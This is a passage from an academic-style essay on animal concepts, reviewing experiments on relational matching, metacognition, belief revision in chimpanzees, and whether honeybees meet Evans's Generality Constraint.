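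In the first session with size, one crow chose the relational match on 9 of 12 trials and the other on 11 of 12. Across the first sessions of all three phases, the crows scored 27 and 29 out of 36, where guessing would give 18. Over all eight sessions, the first crow scored 61 per cent on relational trials with colour, and the other relational scores were between 71 and 78 per cent. The crows did about as well on relational trials as on identity trials.

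A weakness of the design is that the crows could have begun to learn the relational rule during the test. On the identity trials, the pair that matched the sample exactly also had the same relation as the sample, so the crows got food for choices that fit the rule. Their high scores in the first session make this less likely, since they had little time to learn, but do not rule it out.

Dymond and Stewart (2016), in *Relational and Analogical Reasoning in Comparative Cognition*, list further problems. The experimenter could not see the birds and had to judge their choices by sound during training, and Smirnova and colleagues reported no check of one observer's scores against another's. Dymond and Stewart also suggest that the crows might have heard or smelled the worms. That could have helped on identity trials, when only one cup was worth opening, but on relational trials both cups held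 worms. They also suspect that repeating trials biased the results, but Smirnova and colleagues repeated a trial only if the crow made no choice, so the birds did not get a second chance after a mistake.

Dymond and Stewart cite a more serious objection from Vonk. A crow might see each card as a single pattern, register whether it contains one colour or two, and choose the card with the same number of colours as the sample. This is still identity matching, based on the number of colours, and the crow need not compare the two items on any card. Vonk suggested using samples whose two items are the same in one respect and different in another, such as two different shapes of the same colour, with other combinations of shape and colour on the choice cards. A crow relying on how mixed a card looks ought to do worse with these.

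Amazon parrots, like crows, matched relations without training on the task, according to Obozova, Smirnova and colleagues in *Analogical reasoning in amazons*. *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, a philosophical thesis, uses results of this kind to argue that some animals have concepts. Its premises are that success at relational matching requires awareness of the relations same and different, and that awareness of abstract relations requires concepts. The argument depends on the first premise, which the crows' success does not support if Vonk's explanation is right.

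### Judging variety instead of sameness

Vonk's objection to the crow study resembles one that Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) had already made against nearly all such experiments. In *Darwin's mistake*, they argue that an animal can pass both standard tasks by estimating how varied a display is, without representing a relation between two things. In a same/different task, it gives one response when the variety is low and the other when it is high. In relational matching, it picks the pair that is about as varied as the sample.

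Edward Wasserman and colleagues, who found evidence for this, measured variety as entropy, a quantity from information theory. To calculate it, take each kind of icon in a display and find its share *p* of all the icons:

entropy = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

If all the icons are alike, that one kind has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. If sixteen icons are all different, each has a share of 1/16 and the entropy is 4. If there are two icons and they differ, each has a share of 1/2 and the entropy is 1. So a display of identical icons has zero entropy whatever its size, but the entropy of a display whose icons all differ falls as the number of icons falls.

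An animal that judges by entropy should therefore find "different" displays hard and "same" displays easy when they contain few icons. Joël Fagot and colleagues found this pattern in baboons. They taught two baboons and two people relational matching with sixteen icons in each display, and all four did well with new icons. When they cut the sample to two icons, the people's scores hardly changed. The baboons' scores also held steady on "same" trials but fell to chance on "different" trials. Pigeons trained with arrays of sixteen icons also failed when only two were left, either falling to chance or responding "same" to everything.

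Katz and Wright thought that a species should get credit for the concept only if it could judge pairs, because a pair has no overall texture that could reveal the answer. Their pigeons and monkeys trained on pairs and transferred fully, so pigeons don't need a large array, and the result can't be explained by one item standing out from many. The animals could still have been judging variety, since the entropy of a pair is either 0 or 1, and an animal with enough practice might learn to tell these apart.

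To rule out that an animal is only judging how varied the items look, the experimenter needs pairs that look different but count as the same. Dalila Bovet and Jacques Vauclair trained baboons to treat two objects as the same if both were food or neither was, and as different otherwise. Although the baboons had already learned to judge whether objects looked the same and to sort them into food and non-food, they needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they were right on 80 per cent of trials with new pairs. They passed, so at least some animals can judge sameness by something other than visual variety. But their slow progress suggests that being able to judge whether objects looked the same helped them little in judging whether they were the same kind of thing.

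### The claim about perceptual relations

Penn and colleagues conclude from such results that humans and other animals both learn about relations they can perceive, but that only humans reinterpret these relations in terms of relations between roles and reason systematically about them. In their sense, an animal has the concept of sameness only if the concept doesn't depend on any particular cue and the animal can use it in other inferences. They find no evidence that any nonhuman animal understands what "sameness" in one task has in common with "sameness" in another.

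Penn and colleagues also don't accept that relational matching is analogy. Two identical objects have interchangeable roles in the relation of sameness, but in "John loves Mary" the lover and the loved have different roles. An analogy usually maps roles of this second kind from one situation to another, and an animal can't compare them by appearance. The only evidence of such reasoning in an animal that they discuss comes from Sarah, a chimpanzee who had learned to use plastic tokens as words. In 1981 her experimenters reported that she had matched the relation between a padlock and a key to the relation between a tin can and a can opener. When Penn and colleagues wrote, nobody had repeated the result with her or any other animal. In later tests with geometric figures, Sarah turned out to be counting the features that changed within each pair. She treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent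 to a change of size and shading, because each was two changes.

Penn and colleagues make the same distinction for relations other than sameness. They discuss an experiment in which eight hooded crows learned to choose between coloured cards in a series from A to E, where A beat B, B beat C, and so on. The experimenters then tested whether the crows would prefer B to D, a pair they had never seen. Association could explain this preference if B had the better record of reward, so the experimenters gave the crows many extra trials on which D beat E, to give D the stronger link with food. For half the crows, a circle on the underside of each card, visible after they had chosen, got smaller from A to E. Those crows still chose B over D, while crows that saw circles of one size chose at random or preferred D. Penn and colleagues accept that reward alone cannot explain this. They think the crows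 may have ordered the cards along something like a line, which would not require them to understand that the relation "bigger than" carries over from one pair to the next.

The bees' transfer from smells to colours is a partial counterexample to the claim that animals always tie sameness to one kind of cue, but the circuit of Cope and colleagues may explain it. The crows' success after learning only identity matching is another, though Vonk's objection limits it. Neither result meets the requirement that the animal can use sameness in further inferences, which no same/different task tests. Penn and colleagues' view of what the tasks can show is well supported. Their stronger claim, that there is evidence that animals lack the ability, rests largely on animals failing or learning slowly, which can happen for other reasons.

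Dymond and Stewart reach a similar view of analogy in a different way. They think people are distinguished by their ability to relate things on the basis of arbitrary cues. A child who hears that Mr X is taller than Mr Y will say that Mr Y is smaller, although the names give no clue to height. In their simplest test, experimenters teach a subject to choose red when it sees a horizontal line, then check, without reward, whether it will choose the horizontal line when it sees red. Murray Sidman and colleagues gave this test to rhesus monkeys, baboons and five-year-old children, and only the children passed. Dymond and Stewart know of one sea lion that reportedly passed a test of this sort after training with many examples, but others had not repeated the result when they wrote.

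### Attention, training and words

Another explanation for the gap is that animals and people differ mostly in what they attend to and how much relevant practice they have had. Mercado and Scagel (2023), in *Second verse, same as the first*, argue that learning a relational concept may depend more on the capacity to shift attention than on representations that only humans have. They think working through many similar problems helps an animal redirect its attention to what the items have in common. The set-size results fit this account, and so do Wright's pigeons, since pecking the sample twenty times led them to learn to match rather than learn whole displays. Blaming bad training after every failure would make the account too easy to defend. It is stronger when researchers specify the necessary training condition beforehand, as Katz and Wright could with the number of pictures.

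Learning symbols may be one way to direct an animal's attention to relations. David Premack at first reported that only chimpanzees with language training passed the two standard tasks, and *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* holds that chimpanzees can match relations and complete analogies once they have learned words for same and different. In a later study by Roger Thompson and colleagues, four chimpanzees that had learned symbols for same and different, or for numbers, passed relational matching, and a fifth that had learned no symbols failed. With only one untrained chimpanzee, the study can't show that symbols caused the difference. The crows and parrots matched relations without learning symbols, as did three orangutans and a gorilla that Vonk tested, so animals don't need symbols to pass.

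Children can also fail these tasks. Zhu (2025), in *Preschoolers Represent Abstract Relations Predicated on Kind Membership*, tested 192 American preschoolers on relational matching where the pairs were the same or different in kind. Without training, four-year-olds failed with familiar kinds. With training that used nouns for the objects, four- and five-year-olds succeeded, but three-year-olds still failed. With unfamiliar kinds, training with nouns worked and training with adjectives did not, which suggests that the nouns drew the children's attention to each object's kind. Someone who tested only the untrained four-year-olds might have concluded that children of that age cannot represent the relation. An animal that fails may likewise be able to represent it, although experimenters cannot use nouns to train most animals.

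In *Relational reasoning in wild bumblebees revisited* (2023), bumblebees could match objects across two displays either by how they looked or by their position among other objects. The bees mostly matched by look when the displays were far apart and showed no preference when the displays were close together. The experiment shows what bumblebees attend to when they have a choice, but not whether they could learn to use position alone.

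Watanabe and Tsuji (2026), in *Budgerigars show limited learning in a visual XYX/XXY sequence task*, tested whether budgerigars could recognize a pattern of repetition in pictures. The birds saw three pictures in a row, and either the second or the third repeated the first. In an earlier experiment with sounds, five of six budgerigars had recognized the patterns in entirely new sounds from the first presentation. With pictures, two of Watanabe and Tsuji's four birds failed the basic training despite more than 10,000 trials. A third failed when the set of pictures grew, and the fourth finished training but did not transfer to new pictures. Eight of ten students learned a simpler version of the task, in 28.5 trials on average, and transferred perfectly.

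Watanabe and Tsuji conclude that the earlier success depended on the budgerigars' specialized hearing, since these birds learn new calls throughout their lives. Only one bird reached the final test, so the experiment is weak evidence about budgerigars. But if they are right, a budgerigar can recognize a relation among sounds that it cannot recognize among pictures. That would support Penn and colleagues' view that animals tie such relations to particular cues, and it would mean that testing only one sense can miss an ability the animal has in another.

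## Detecting one's own mistakes

In every sorting and transfer test, the experimenter counts the animal's errors, and can also look for signs that the animal notices them. Someone who mistakes a distant bush for a small tree may correct himself as he walks towards it, without being told. To do this, he needs some idea of what a tree is that doesn't depend on how the bush looked from far away. Allen used this ability as the basis for his account of when to credit an animal with a concept.

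### Allen's three conditions

In *Animal Concepts Revisited*, Allen proposed that it is reasonable to attribute a concept of X to an animal that meets three conditions:

1. It systematically discriminates some Xs from some non-Xs.
2. It can detect some of its own errors in telling Xs from non-Xs.
3. Because it can detect those errors, it can learn to tell Xs from non-Xs better.

The animal doesn't have to catch every mistake, but it must improve because it detected some of its errors. Improvement alone is not enough, since nearly every trained animal improves.

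Allen argues that an animal can detect its own error only by comparing its classification with something other than its current perception, which led it to make the mistake. So the animal needs an internal standard that represents its world independently of what it is perceiving now. Allen thinks such a standard deserves to be called a concept.

One gap in this argument is that an animal can change its response without noticing that the first one was wrong. Suppose a pigeon pecks at a blurred picture of a bush and stops when the picture becomes sharp. It may only have responded differently to two different views. To show that it noticed a mistake, an experimenter would need some sign that the earlier response still mattered to it, such as an attempt to undo that response or more caution with the next blurred picture.

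Another problem is that a creature that learns only from missing rewards seems to meet all three conditions. In Soto and Wasserman's model, when a pigeon pecks at a picture of celery and gets no food, the picture's features lose strength, and the pigeon becomes less likely to peck at celery. It discriminates, something in it registers an error, and it discriminates better as a result. The stored strengths also persist from one picture to the next, so they don't depend on what the bird is seeing now.

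But the model's error depends on whether food arrives, not on whether the picture shows a tree. If the feeder jams and a picture of a real tree with the same total strength as the celery brings no food, the tree's features lose just as much strength as the celery's did. The rule therefore doesn't distinguish a tree that brought no food from celery that the bird mistook for a tree. An animal with a standard for trees could respond differently in the two cases, for instance by continuing to sort the picture with other trees when sorting brought a different reward. So Allen's argument works only if the internal standard is a standard for being an X. The experimenter should also look for error detection before any reward could arrive, because the animal can learn from a missing reward that it was wrong.

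Davidson would say that Allen requires too little for detecting an error. Davidson's example is a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. The man realizes that his earlier belief was false, so he must have the idea of a belief, and of a reality that doesn't depend on what he believes. Davidson thought nobody can have these ideas without language. If he is right, no animal can detect an error in the full sense. Allen assumes that an animal can register a mismatch between its classification and its standard without thinking about beliefs.

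Some evidence from the wild seems to fit Allen's conditions. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Young monkeys sometimes give the wrong call, and they make fewer mistakes as they get older. Some philosophers take this to show that vervets detect and correct their own errors. But the young monkeys might improve because adults respond differently to right and wrong calls, or because their eyesight and attention mature, so they may not be correcting themselves.

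### Revising what counts as evidence

Allen's conditions are related to a requirement that Allen and Hauser set eight years earlier, that an animal with a concept be able to revise what it takes as evidence. For example, when people stopped treating a missing pulse as proof of death, they trusted that sign less but kept the same idea of death.

Allen and Hauser proposed an experiment to test whether a vervet mother can disregard her infant's distress call, a sign she normally trusts, once the infant has died. She might look up, search or do nothing, but each response has more than one explanation, so they worked out some comparisons that would narrow the explanations down.

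If she looks up as usual, she may still have a concept of death, because her response may have changed too slightly for an observer to see.

A mother who becomes agitated when she hears her dead infant's call may expect to find the infant, or she may be surprised because she knew it was dead. Allen and Hauser suggest comparing a mother who saw a leopard carry her infant away with another female who knows only that the infant is no longer with the group. If the call startles only the mother, the likely reason is what she saw.

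If she does nothing, what that shows depends on the timing. Young vervets are rarely apart from the group for more than an hour or two, and infants never move to another group, so after several days she is unlikely to think that hers is only missing. Her response also has to stop soon after the death, because if it fades over many unanswered calls, she may have learned only that calls from that voice lead to nothing. Hauser had some unpublished evidence that vervets' responses change quickly. Even then, a mother who does nothing may have mistaken the call for another infant's.

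An obvious control would be to remove living infants and play their calls to their mothers, but Allen and Hauser considered doing this to wild groups unacceptable. Captive groups are a poor substitute because keepers often take animals away for medical tests and then return them, so a disappearance means less to the others.

Their experiment with a drugged companion comes closer to Allen's later conditions, because animals that are not fooled a second time have learned from a mistake. But the companion reveals the mistake by reviving, so the experiment doesn't test whether the animals can detect a mistake unaided.

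### Declining a hard trial

Other psychologists have studied the question with laboratory tasks that let an animal refuse a trial it would probably get wrong. They call the ability metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.

In 1995, J. David Smith and colleagues published the first such study, with a bottlenose dolphin. The dolphin learned to press a left paddle when it heard a tone of 2,100 hertz and a right paddle for any lower tone, down to 1,200 hertz. It made more mistakes as the lower tones approached 2,100 hertz, usually by pressing the left paddle. The experimenters then added a third paddle, which replaced the current tone with an easy one of 1,200 hertz. The dolphin rarely pressed this paddle after low tones and pressed it more often as the tones approached 2,100 hertz.

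The dolphin declined the trials it was likely to get wrong. It may have felt unsure, but *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Robert Hampton, 2009) describes three kinds of explanation for such behavior that don't require an animal to monitor its own mind.

- **Cues in the test.** The hard trials were always the ones with tones near 2,100 hertz. The dolphin may have learned that such tones seldom led to a reward and that the third paddle was a better choice when it heard them.
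- **Cues in the animal's own behaviour.** Animals often hesitate when they don't know the answer, and the experimenters saw the dolphin behave differently when it heard difficult tones. It may have learned to press the third paddle whenever it had been hesitating. An onlooker could use the same cue.
- **Competition between responses.** All three paddles were available at once. On an easy trial, the dolphin had a strong tendency to press the left or right paddle at once. On a hard trial it had no such tendency, so it was more likely to press the third paddle.

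Hampton's fourth explanation is introspection, in which the animal responds to its own uncertainty or the weakness of its memory. Since animals can't report what they introspect, he thinks researchers can support this explanation only by ruling out the others.

The experimenters could easily have checked whether the dolphin was relying on cues in the test by changing the standard tone to 3,100 hertz and using lower tones from 2,200 hertz upwards. A dolphin that declined whenever it felt unsure would have declined tones near 3,100 hertz immediately, whereas one that had learned to avoid tones near 2,100 hertz would have had to learn to avoid the new ones.

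Smith and colleagues removed this kind of cue in a 1998 study of memory in two macaques. Each monkey saw four shapes, one after another, and then a single shape. It could report whether that shape had been on the list or decline to answer. The monkeys declined more often when the shape came from the middle of the list, which monkeys, like people, remember less well than the beginning and end. They could not have learned which shapes were hard, because the experimenters assigned 101 shapes to places on the list at random, and nothing about the test shape revealed its place.

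The monkeys could still have used their hesitation to decide when to decline. One of them often declined when the shape had not been on the list, even though it usually got those questions right. Hampton suggests that if it was slow to answer them, it may have been responding to its slowness rather than to doubt about its memory.

In Hampton's 2001 experiment, macaques chose whether to take a memory test before they saw it. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then could either take the test, with a favourite food for a right answer, or decline and receive a less desirable food for certain. On other trials, it had to take the test.

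The trials without a choice show how accurate a monkey is when it cannot decline the test. Suppose a monkey remembers the picture half the time and otherwise guesses among four pictures. It will score 62.5 per cent when it has to take every test. If it declines tests at random, it will score the same on those it takes. If it declines whenever it has forgotten, it will be right on every test it takes. Hampton's monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they had to take it, so their choices depended on something connected with how well they remembered.

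Hampton then sometimes left out the picture at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined most of these tests. They also declined more often after longer waits. These results make it unlikely that the monkeys were relying on cues in the test. They also could not have relied on their own hesitation over the answers, because they chose whether to take the test before seeing them. Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely explanation. The monkeys may instead have noticed whether they were alert or inattentive, perhaps from their posture. To explain the trials without a picture, this account must also assume that seeing a picture makes a monkey alert.

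### Betting on an answer already given

The animals in these studies showed doubt before they answered. A monkey that declines a test has not made a mistake, so it can't have detected one. To meet Allen's condition, an animal must classify something wrongly and then detect the error.

Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace came closer to testing this in 2007. Their monkeys answered a question and then, before learning whether the answer was right, bet a large or small number of on-screen tokens on it. The experimenters exchanged the tokens for food once the monkeys had collected enough. The monkeys tended to bet more after right answers than after wrong ones, and they continued to do so when the experimenters moved them from tests of perception to tests of memory.

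Because the bet came after the answer, it did not compete with it, and the transfer between tests rules out cues that belong to particular pictures. The monkeys' own speed remains a possible cue. They took longer over wrong answers than right ones, and they also bet less after slow answers. A monkey that had learned "bet less after a slow answer" could apply the rule in any kind of test. Hampton's verdicts on five of the designs show which explanations remain for each:

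| Experiment | Cues in the test | Cues in the animal's behaviour | Competition between responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin declining hard tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Macaques declining questions about a list | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Macaques declining a memory test before seeing it | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Macaques betting on answers | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |
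| Apes and macaques looking into tubes before choosing | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible |

In the last experiment, the animals could bend down and look into several tubes for hidden food before choosing a tube. Chimpanzees, orangutans and macaques mostly looked when they had not seen where the food went, and chose immediately when they had.

Even if the monkeys did not base their bets on how quickly they had answered, the betting experiment has another limit as a test of error detection. A monkey that was unsure before it answered will still be unsure afterwards, so it will bet low without having detected a mistake. It would be more useful to compare bets on quick wrong answers with bets on equally quick right answers, because the monkeys answer quickly when they are confident. If they bet less on the wrong answers, it would be hard to explain the difference by hesitation or earlier doubt.

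Stephen Ferrigno, Kornell and Jessica Cantlon later found that the confidence monkeys showed in their bets followed conspicuous features of the pictures instead of the monkeys' accuracy. Beran (2019), in *Animal Metacognition*, a review of ten years of research, considers this very important because people make the same kind of error when they judge their own confidence. The finding may well show that monkeys and people judge confidence in similar ways, but it is also a reason not to treat a high or low bet as a report on whether the animal answered correctly.

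### Whether the monkeys are monitoring themselves

In an earlier article also called *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that formal models had shown that in some of the tasks simple associative learning could make an animal look as if it were monitoring its uncertainty. But they argued that association explains some of the most important results poorly. They wanted researchers to study how the animals make these decisions instead of concentrating on whether association could account for everything.

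Such models led Jonathon Crystal to doubt his own evidence for metacognition in rats. He and Allison Foote had found that rats declined difficult trials more often than easy ones, which he at first took as evidence of metacognition. Smith and colleagues then showed that a model without metacognition could produce similar results. Crystal now recommends that researchers test every claim against such models. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti, who had a simple behavioural model of their own, went further and argued that even data their model couldn't explain would not strengthen the case for metacognition. They are right that the failure of one model doesn't prove a particular alternative, but the case for some other explanation is stronger when an experiment rules out the associative explanations that anyone has worked out in detail.

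Evidence from pigeons was weak in 2009 but has since improved. For example, Castro and Wasserman found that pigeons learned to use a response that gave them more information about a difficult discrimination, and transferred that response to new discriminations.

By 2019, according to Beran, there was more agreement that associative learning alone could not explain many of the results. Beran has taken one side in the dispute, but some of his opponents agree on this point. Peter Carruthers and David Williams accept that monkeys make flexible decisions under deliberate control, but deny that the monkeys are thinking about their own minds. On their view, a monkey that declines a trial is estimating a risk, and an ape that looks into a tube is curious about what is there.

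Carruthers and Williams support this with a study of people that they ran with Nicholson and others. Autistic participants did as well as non-autistic participants on a task like the monkeys', but did worse when they had to state how confident they were. People who were better at working out what others were thinking were also better at judging their own confidence. Carruthers and Williams infer that declining hard trials and judging one's own confidence are different abilities. Joëlle Proust replies that an animal can reliably monitor whether it is succeeding in finding something out without representing its mental states as mental states, and that this still counts as metacognition.

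Allen's conditions don't require an animal to think about its own mind, so accepting them doesn't mean siding with Proust. But the view of Carruthers and Williams still makes it hard to use these experiments as evidence of concepts, because a monkey that represents only that a bet is risky may have no representation of what it got wrong. The dolphin was sorting tones and the macaques were mostly remembering pictures, so even perfect self-monitoring in these tasks wouldn't show that an animal has a standard for a kind of thing, such as trees. The experiments would bear more directly on Allen's conditions if the monkeys sorted new photographs of trees and other things, got no food for right answers, and bet on each choice. The experimenters could then check whether the monkeys bet low more often when they were wrong, and whether they sorted better afterwards.

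### Evidence against earlier evidence

In research on belief revision, animals have to reconsider a choice they have already made. Philosophers distinguish two ways new information can count against a belief. Suppose Amy says that it is raining. If someone looks outside and sees a dry street, that overrides her report, because it is evidence that it isn't raining. If he learns that Amy is often wrong about the weather, that undermines her report, because he loses a reason to think it is raining without gaining a reason to think it isn't.

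Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, think many animals can respond without reflection to overriding evidence, which counts against a belief. A gazelle that hears a rustle in the bushes can stop treating the waterhole as safe without thinking about why. They argue that responding to undermining evidence, which casts doubt on earlier evidence, is different because the animal must assess that earlier evidence. This is close to Allen and Hauser's requirement that an animal revise what it takes as a sign of something.

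In an experiment by Takaoka and colleagues, a person pointed to the one of two containers that held food, and dogs followed the pointing. The person then sometimes pointed to the empty container. Afterwards the dogs were less willing to follow that person's pointing, though they followed a new person's. The dogs may have judged that the first person was unreliable.

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, object that the dogs could have behaved this way without assessing the person's reliability. Each time the person pointed to an empty container, the dogs' association between that person's pointing and food grew weaker. The dogs had no such experience with the new person. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal can learn that a source is unreliable only by being misled repeatedly, its later distrust is no evidence that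 it has assessed the source. The same problem applies to wild vervets, which gradually stop responding to a monkey that gives repeated false alarms.

A better test changes the action the informant uses. Blakey and colleagues ran such a test in *Nonverbal Rationality?* with two-year-old children, dogs and pigs. One informant always indicated the right screen and another was right only half the time. Both then indicated a screen with a new action. The children and animals were no less willing to follow the unreliable informant than the reliable one. Adults did distinguish between informants in a later study, *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence*. Since two-year-olds have many concepts by most standards, failing this test is poor evidence that a creature has none.

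### Chimpanzees that change their choice

*Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) describes experiments that avoided training by showing chimpanzees the new evidence directly. The chimpanzees had to find food hidden in one of several boxes. According to the magazine *Nautilus*, the five experiments each included 15 to 23 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda.

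In the first two experiments, a chimpanzee got evidence for one box and chose, then got evidence for the other box and could choose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) reproduces the description of the procedure. In the first experiment, the weak evidence was a rattle from a shaken box and the strong evidence was a view inside through glass. In the second, the weak evidence was traces of food behind a box and the strong evidence was a rattle. On some other trials, the chimpanzee got one piece of evidence, chose once and received whatever was in the box. Because it couldn't know in advance whether its first choice would be final, it had a reason to choose carefully each time.

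*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract on 15 chimpanzees, reports that they changed their choice more often when the weaker evidence came first. In both experiments, a difference this large between the two orders would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Sound was the weaker evidence in one experiment and the stronger in the other, so the chimpanzees were not simply trusting their eyes over their ears. But they could have passed by going to the box whose cue had the stronger link with food, without comparing the cues as evidence.

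Two further experiments, which the news site ScienceAlert describes, make that explanation less plausible but don't rule it out. In one, the experimenters gave strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for another and none for a third, then removed the first box. The chimpanzees mostly chose the box with weak evidence. In the other, the experimenters either rattled the same piece of food a second time or let the chimpanzees hear another piece drop into the box. The chimpanzees gave more weight to the new sound than to the repeated one, although an animal that simply counted food noises might treat them alike.

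The fifth experiment tested whether chimpanzees respond to undermining evidence, which shows that earlier evidence was misleading. In the visual version, a chimpanzee saw what looked like an apple in a box through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed that the apple was a picture stuck to a screen. In the version with sound, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter revealed a stone. In the comparison trials, the experimenter revealed a plain transparent screen or a leaf, neither of which undermined the earlier evidence. The 22 chimpanzees switched boxes significantly more often after seeing the picture or the stone than in the comparison trials. The abstract reports no sign that the effect differed between sight and sound.

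Suppose that the rattle makes food four times as likely to be in the first box as in the second, and that a few crumbs make it twice as likely to be in the second as in the first. Together they favour the first box by two to one. If the chimpanzee then learns that a stone made the rattle, the rattle is no longer evidence of food, and the crumbs alone favour the second box by two to one. Switching is then rational, even though the chimpanzee has learned nothing new about the second box.

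Niederl and Virányi argue that the new evidence in this study overrides the old rather than merely undermining it, because it makes the earlier information irrelevant. Their objection has some force, since a chimpanzee that sees the stone has learned what made the noise and can stop expecting an apple without thinking about rattling as evidence. The objection is limited, though, because the chimpanzees were less likely to switch when they saw a leaf, which isn't an apple either. They seem to have considered whether the object could have made the sound, which takes more than a rule to leave a box when something inedible comes out of it. It still doesn't require a thought about evidence, since a chimpanzee could reason only about objects, concluding that there is something else in the box because a leaf doesn't rattle.

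Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees explicitly represented and weighed the evidence. Christopher Krupenye, who was not involved in the research, also thinks that the chimpanzees were reflecting. But he told Scientific American that he was agnostic about the content of their reflection, since it is unclear how they could represent a proposition such as "I hear rattling, so there's probably an apple" without language.

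The experiments only partly meet Allen's conditions. The chimpanzees discriminated between places where food might be, rather than between a kind of thing and other things. When they saw the stone, they abandoned their choice before it had either brought food or failed to, so a missing reward on that trial can't explain the switch. This is the best evidence so far that an animal can register that the evidence for an earlier classification no longer holds. But the experimenter showed them the stone, and a chimpanzee could switch because the other box now looked better, without registering that it had been wrong.

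The experimenters also did not test whether the chimpanzees sorted better afterwards because they had detected a mistake. To do so, they could let chimpanzees that had mistaken a stone for an apple hear more rattling boxes, with the chance to look inside before choosing. Chimpanzees that had changed what they took as evidence for an apple should look more often than before, even in a box that rattles like the ones that held food. If they also learned to tell the sound of a stone from that of an apple, they would meet the last of Allen's conditions.

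## How much recombination a concept requires

A chimpanzee that learned to tell a rattling apple from a rattling stone might use what it knows about apples only to choose between boxes. Many philosophers would say that to have the concept of an apple, it must also be able to use the same idea in other thoughts, such as that the apple is ripe or that it is under the table. They disagree about how much of this ability a creature needs, and their requirements range from some that honeybees meet to some that even people may not.

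### Evans's condition and the reason for it

The best-known condition is Evans's Generality Constraint, from *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If we can credit someone with the thought that a particular thing a has a property F, Evans wrote, then "he must have the conceptual resources for entertaining the thought that a is G" for every property G that he has a conception of. Evans also thought that someone who can think that a is F should be able to think that b is F, for any other thing b that he can think about.

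Thoughts can overlap in different ways. "John is happy" and "Harry is happy" both ascribe happiness to someone, while "John is happy" and "John is sad" are both about John. Evans explained this by saying that a thought about an object exercises "two separable capacities". Here they are the capacity to think of John and a grasp of what it is to be happy. Someone who can also think of Harry and knows what it is to be sad has the capacities needed for the other two thoughts. If he could not think them, we would have little reason to say that his thought that John is happy had two parts.

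A tourist who has only memorized "Where is the station?" and "The bank is closed" from a phrasebook can't ask where the bank is, because he learned each sentence whole. In the same way, a pigeon that pecks at pictures of trees might have one fixed response to trees and no way of using its representation of trees elsewhere.

To meet the condition, a thinker only has to be able to entertain the thought that Harry is happy, not believe it. Evans added that the property must suit the thing, so the condition doesn't require anyone to be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp later rejected this restriction, and people do seem to understand the sentence about Caesar well enough to deny it.

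### The case for honeybees

In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), Peter Carruthers accepts that concepts are the building blocks of thought, and points out that even this modest requirement excludes some behaviour that looks conceptual. An Australian digger wasp, for example, builds a tower over the hole where she lays her eggs and starts on the bell-shaped top when the tower is three of her own body lengths high. This behaviour gives us no reason to think she could use the idea of three body lengths in any other thought.

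Honeybees seem to do more. A forager that has found food dances in the hive, and the other bees use the dance to find the place. The length of each straight run corresponds to the distance, and its angle from the vertical corresponds to the direction relative to the sun. Carruthers credits a bee with simple practical reasoning, roughly as follows:

- The nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. I am at the hive, and I want nectar. So I should fly 200 metres north.
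- The nectar is 200 metres north of the hive. I am at the nectar, and I want to get back to the hive. So I should fly 200 metres south.

The same belief about the nectar leads to opposite flights, depending on where the bee is and what it wants. An ant that smells oleic acid on something, by contrast, just carries it to the refuse pile. After a different dance, the bee can also represent the nectar as 400 metres south of the hive. Its flights are flexible in other ways too. Aguilera Dreyse (2011), in *Do honeybees have concepts?*, describes bees that experimenters caught after feeding and carried in a dark box to an unfamiliar place. The bees first continued on their old course, then searched until they found a familiar landmark, and then flew straight home along a route they had never taken.

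But honeybees probably fail Evans's test. Carruthers thinks animal minds consist largely of modules, separate mechanisms that each deal with one kind of problem and exchange little information. Bees seem to use one module inside the hive, where they rely on gravity and smell, and another outside, where they rely on the sun. If a concept occurs in only one module, the bee can't combine it with concepts that occur only in the other.

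Carruthers therefore proposes a weak version of the constraint. If a creature can think that a is F, there must be some other property that it could think a has, and some other thing that it could think is F. Suppose a creature has concepts of ten things and ten properties. Evans's strong version requires it to be able to think all 100 combinations. Just 20 could satisfy the weak version, if each thing combined with two properties and each property with two things. Carruthers's wording is looser still, because the creature need not already have concepts of the other property and the other thing, as long as it could acquire them.

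### Objections to the bee argument

Aguilera Dreyse accepts, for the sake of argument, that bees compute and that their minds are modular, but denies that this gives them concepts. He thinks the weak constraint is too easy to satisfy, because a module with a few combinable representations and fixed wiring would meet it even if the bee could never use those representations for anything beyond what they were wired for.

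Aguilera Dreyse also doubts that a bee with separate modules has a single concept where Carruthers sees one. In an invented example, a module for recognizing flowers lets the bee think that the flower is yellow, and a module for navigating lets it think that the hive is yellow. Evans meant that someone who thinks both thoughts uses the same grasp of yellow in each, but this bee would use two different capacities. The concept of a hive raises a similar problem. If only the indoor module represents the smell of wax and only the outdoor one represents blue, the bee can think that the hive smells of wax while inside it and that the hive is blue while outside it, but never both together. Carruthers accepts that the bee has several internal languages, one for each module. Aguilera Dreyse replies that unless the representations work together in some consistent way, we might as well say that the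 bee has two ways of sorting and no concept of a hive.

The objection about yellow depends on how a bee's brain is wired, which an invented example can't show. If both modules get colour information from the same part of the visual system, the bee may have one representation of yellow with two uses. Experimenters could look for this by teaching bees something new about yellow while they forage and checking whether it changes how they respond to a yellow hive.

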